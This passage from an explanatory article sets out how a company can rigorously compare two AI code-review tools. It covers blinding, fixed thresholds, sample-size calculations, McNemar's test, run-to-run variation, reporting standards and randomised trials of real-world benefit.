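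Faults in recent changes haven't had time to surface. The company can address this by running X and Y on each change the day its author opens it, then storing the comments without showing them to anyone. Neither model can have memorized the fix, because it doesn't exist yet, and experts can later use several months of bug reports to judge the comments. By then, though, the vendors may have replaced the tested versions of X and Y.

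The company should also record whether an AI system wrote each change and, if so, which one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that AI authors and reviewers may share failure modes if they are built on related models. They recommend comparing human-written and AI-written changes of similar size from the same repository, with the same language and kind of task.

### Freezing the reviewers and the rules

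A study must define each reviewer as a particular model version with particular instructions, tools and effort setting. The service used to reach the model can also affect its answers. When Farrag ran out of credit with the service that connected to GPT-6 Luna, Farrag collected the remaining 967 answers through the vendor's own coding agent at high effort. Only ten of those answers concerned programs in the main analysis, and Farrag logged the route of every answer, so readers can judge the effect.

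X and Y should review each change at about the same time, in random order, so that an unannounced update to a model or service is less likely to affect only one of them. Neither should see the other's comments. Identical instructions may favour the reviewer they suit, so it would be better to give each reviewer the set-up the company would use, and to spend the same amount of time tuning each one.

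If a reviewer rates its comments, the company should use earlier changes to choose the rating a comment needs to be posted, then keep that threshold fixed during the study. If the company tried ten thresholds on the study's own changes and reported the best result, part of that result would be luck. The company should also choose the main measure and the smallest difference that would affect its decision before the study begins. Farrag decided beforehand that a prompt would have to raise false rejections by five percentage points to matter in practice. The measured increase was 5.4 points, but its interval included five, so the study couldn't determine whether the true increase was above or below five.

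Experts need a written definition of a fault, and they should judge the code as it was when the author opened the pull request. Before seeing any comments, they should search some of the changes for faults, including changes that both reviewers passed. They should then get the comments from X and Y in a common format and in random order. If both reviewers allege the same fault, the experts should judge it once so that both reviewers get the same verdict.

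Small clues can undo the blinding. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested a scoring model on a mix of real and fabricated claims about code, and had to discard the first set because the labels and the alternating order revealed which claims were real. Experts can also be too quick to accept that a vague comment identifies a fault. Yang and colleagues required their judges to quote the passage in which the AI reviewer raised the concern.

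If the definition of a fault has to change halfway through, the experts should recheck every item, including those on which X and Y agree. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels after collecting the data, changed 11, and reported results under both the original and the corrected labels.

### How many changes are enough?

To estimate a sensitivity S to within L either way, with 95% confidence, the study needs about

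$$\text{faults} = \frac{1.96^2 \times S(1-S)}{L^2} \qquad \text{changes} = \frac{\text{faults}}{\text{prevalence}}$$

*A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) attributes this formula to Buderer. For a sensitivity near 60% and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.24/0.0025, or about 370 faults. If 10% of changes are faulty, the company needs about 3,700 randomly sampled changes. Halving the margin would quadruple both numbers. A planner who has no idea what the sensitivity will be can assume 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. With a 5-point margin, the formula then gives about 3,840 changes, and the slightly more conservative table in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* gives 4,020.

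The same sample would contain 3,330 sound changes, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 10% to within 1 percentage point. Faulty changes are scarcer, so the need to measure sensitivity determines how large the study must be.

At half an hour per change, checking all 3,700 would take 1,850 hours, nearly a working year. If X, Y or both flag about 700 of the changes, experts could check all of these and a random 500 of the 3,000 that both passed. That reduces the number of checks to 1,200, but the margin of error for a sensitivity of 60% grows from 5 points to about 9, because each missed fault in the sample represents six among the 3,000.

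### Comparing X and Y on the same faults

A comparison can manage with fewer faults than two separate measurements if both reviewers examine the same changes. Suppose the sample contains 200 faults, each in a different change:

| | Y finds it | Y misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X finds it** | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| **X misses it** | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| **Total** | 104 | 96 | 200 |

X has a sensitivity of 60% and Y of 52%. The 90 faults that both find and the 66 that both miss don't favour either reviewer, so McNemar's test looks only at the other 44. If X and Y were equally sensitive, each of the 44 would be as likely to fall to X alone as to Y alone, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the 30–14 split is from even:

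$$z = \frac{30-14}{\sqrt{30+14}} = 2.41$$

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. Adding up the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives 0.023. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact version is too conservative, and recommend a "mid-p" version that subtracts the probability of the observed split. Here that gives 0.023 − 0.007 = 0.016, the same as the first p-value. The mid-p version's false-positive rate never exceeded the nominal 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined.

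The difference of 8 points has a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14 points. If the company had tested X and Y on separate sets of 200 faults and found the same two sensitivities, the interval would have run from −2 to 18. Separate sets would need about 460 faults each to match the paired design's precision.

Two hundred faults are still slightly too few. If the true difference is 8 points and, as here, 22% of the faults are found by one reviewer but missed by the other, a study of this size would detect the difference about two times in three. It would need about 270 faults, or 2,700 changes, to detect it four times in five.

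Because the 66 faults that both reviewers miss don't enter McNemar's formula, experts can make this comparison by checking only the flags.

The study should make the same comparison on the sound changes, because X may find more faults simply by flagging more. If the 200 faulty changes are 10% of the sample, the other 1,800 are sound. Suppose both reviewers flag 80 of these, X alone flags another 100 and Y alone flags another 60. Their false-positive rates are 10% and 7.8%, and d′ is 1.53 for X and 1.47 for Y. X's lead in sensitivity is statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from a lower threshold for flagging. X finds 16 more faults but also raises 40 more false alarms, and Y could probably do much the same with a lower threshold.

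If Y is cheaper, the company may want to know whether Y is nearly as good. To find out, it has to set a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. A p-value above 0.05 isn't enough, because a very small study almost always produces one. Shen and colleagues set a margin of 15 points when they compared Opus at medium and high effort. Opus accepted 1.8 points more wrong patches at medium effort, with an interval from −6.5 to 10.8, so medium effort passed. A team that cares about missed faults might find 15 points too lenient. With a margin of 10, Y would fail in the example because X could be 14 points better.

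### Repeated runs aren't extra changes

A language model can find a fault on one run and miss it on the next. Repeating the reviews shows how often this happens, but it doesn't add changes to the sample. Kwon ran several versions of an AI review process three times each on eight programs with planted faults. One version found the fault in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. A test that treated each version's 24 runs as independent gave a p-value of 0.017.

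The first version did better on five programs, and the two versions tied on three. The probability that all five differences would favor the same version by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, so the p-value is 0.0625. Kwon learned little from most of the runs, because in 21 of the 32 combinations of program and version, the reviewer found the fault either every time or never. Kwon concluded that the study needed 12 to 25 programs rather than more runs.

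Suppose a quarter of the variation in whether X finds a fault comes from the run and the rest from the fault itself. Three runs on each of 200 faults would then be about as informative as one run on 240 faults. If the company will run its reviewer once per change, it can use the first run for the main comparison and rerun the reviewer on a random subset of changes to measure the variation. A reviewer also tends to find or miss faults in the same change together, so the analysis should treat each change as one unit. Farrag grouped each Python problem with its Java translation for the same reason.

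### When people are part of the test

If the company cares more about what its developers find with the help of X or Y, it needs a study with several developers and many changes. Radiologists call this design a multi-reader multi-case study. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a fully crossed version, in which every reader interprets every case with each test, in random order, and often waits at least a month before seeing the same case again.

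Both the developers and the changes are samples. Five developers might happen to work well with X when most of their colleagues wouldn't, just as 100 changes might happen to contain the kind of fault that X is good at. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show how much it costs to allow for both. They used data from five radiologists to plan a study with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC:

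| Conclusions apply to | Cases needed with five readers |
|---|---|
| Those five readers, any similar cases | 126 |
| Any similar readers, those particular cases | 166 |
| Any similar readers and cases | 213 |

With three readers, even 2,000 cases weren't enough for the broadest conclusion. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more.

A developer who has found a bug in a colleague's code may well remember it a month later. Using different developers for X and Y avoids this, but it takes more people. In Hillis and Schartz's example, eight readers who used both tests on 134 cases gave the same statistical power as 20 readers who each used one test on 135 cases. When the AI reviewers work alone, X and Y aren't a sample from a larger group, because the company will use those exact products.

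### What the report should contain

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for such studies in medical journals, developed with more than 240 people. It has 40 items, 18 of them new or modified for AI, and most carry over to code review with little change.

Researchers who follow the STARD-AI checklist report the full table of test results against the reference standard, so readers can calculate any measure they prefer. They also report confidence intervals, the reasoning behind the sample size, and whether they set each threshold in advance. A flow diagram would show how many changes entered the study, how many the experts checked, and what happened to the rest. Other items cover the severity of the faults, whether faults are as common in the sample as in normal use, how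 the reference standard's assessors were blinded, who funded the study, and whether others can audit the stored outputs.

Studies usually give too little attention to the items on missing and unclear results. In Kwon's study, an outside tool produced no output in 7 of 24 runs. It found 9 planted faults, a rate of 38% if all runs are counted and 53% if only those with output are. Kwon counted the empty runs as misses, but recorded that rule together with the list of empty runs, so it wasn't fixed in advance. Counting them as misses is right if a developer would also have got an empty review, but not if the test equipment caused the failure.

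### From accuracy to benefit

Even if the study shows that X is more accurate than Y, users may not see fewer bugs. Authors can ignore X's comments or break something while acting on them. Automated tests might have caught the extra faults X finds anyway, and developers who trust X may read the code less carefully.

Medicine has long had this problem with diagnostic tests. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* explains that a change in treatment is evidence of a new test's benefit only if the test is more accurate and the change improves health. An accepted comment is like a change in treatment, so it is evidence of benefit only if the AI reviewer is more accurate and the resulting revision improves the work. According to *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, an analysis of many randomised trials of diagnostic tests found that the tests' effects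 on doctors' decisions did not correlate with their effects on patients, and that accuracy was a poor guide to clinical usefulness.

Direct evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns changes to reviewer X or Y and counts the faults that reach users. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, note that such trials are rare for medical tests, although they are the standard for treatments. Software companies can run randomised trials, as Meta did in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*. Reviews took longer when human reviewers could see AI-written fixes, apparently because they felt obliged to check them. A test of the fixes' accuracy would not have detected this delay, which Meta removed by hiding the fixes from reviewers by default while still showing them to authors.

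The main obstacle is the number of changes the study would need. Suppose that 10% of submitted changes contain a fault, authors fix three-quarters of the faults a reviewer points out, and a fifth of the remaining faults reach users. Then 1.10% of changes reviewed by X would harm users, compared with 1.22% of those reviewed by Y. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 125,000 changes per group.

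*Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* concerns a more efficient design, which randomises only the cases on which the two tests disagree. In the example, X and Y disagree on 204 of the 2,000 changes. If the company used this design, it would need to run both reviewers on about 58,000 changes and randomise the roughly 6,000 on which they disagree. This assumes that authors respond alike to X and Y when both flag a change. The design also can't detect a general loss of care among developers, because the same people would work with both reviewers. To measure that, the company would have to randomise whole teams, which takes even more changes.

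Someone also has to trace each fault to the change that caused it. Counting later bug fixes is a crude substitute. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week if their change was AI-assisted. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may have been busier.

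### A version for a small team

A small team can run both reviewers once on its next 500 changes, with the settings fixed and the comments hidden. Two developers who didn't write the code then check the flags without knowing which reviewer made them. If X and Y perform as in the example, the developers will have about 95 flagged changes to check. At 20 minutes per change, this will take each developer about four days.

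The 500 changes would contain about 50 faults, including about 11 that one reviewer finds and the other misses. Those 11 would have to split 9–2 or wider for the result to be statistically significant, which is a difference of at least 14 points in sensitivity. The study would detect the true difference of 8 points only about a quarter of the time.

The team also cannot estimate absolute sensitivity, because nobody searches for faults in the changes that both reviewers passed. It can say that X finds 15% more faults than Y, but both might be missing most of them. The result applies to this team's code, and one run per change doesn't show how much each reviewer varies between runs. The team should commit to 500 changes before it looks at any results, because stopping as soon as one reviewer is ahead would make chance differences look real.
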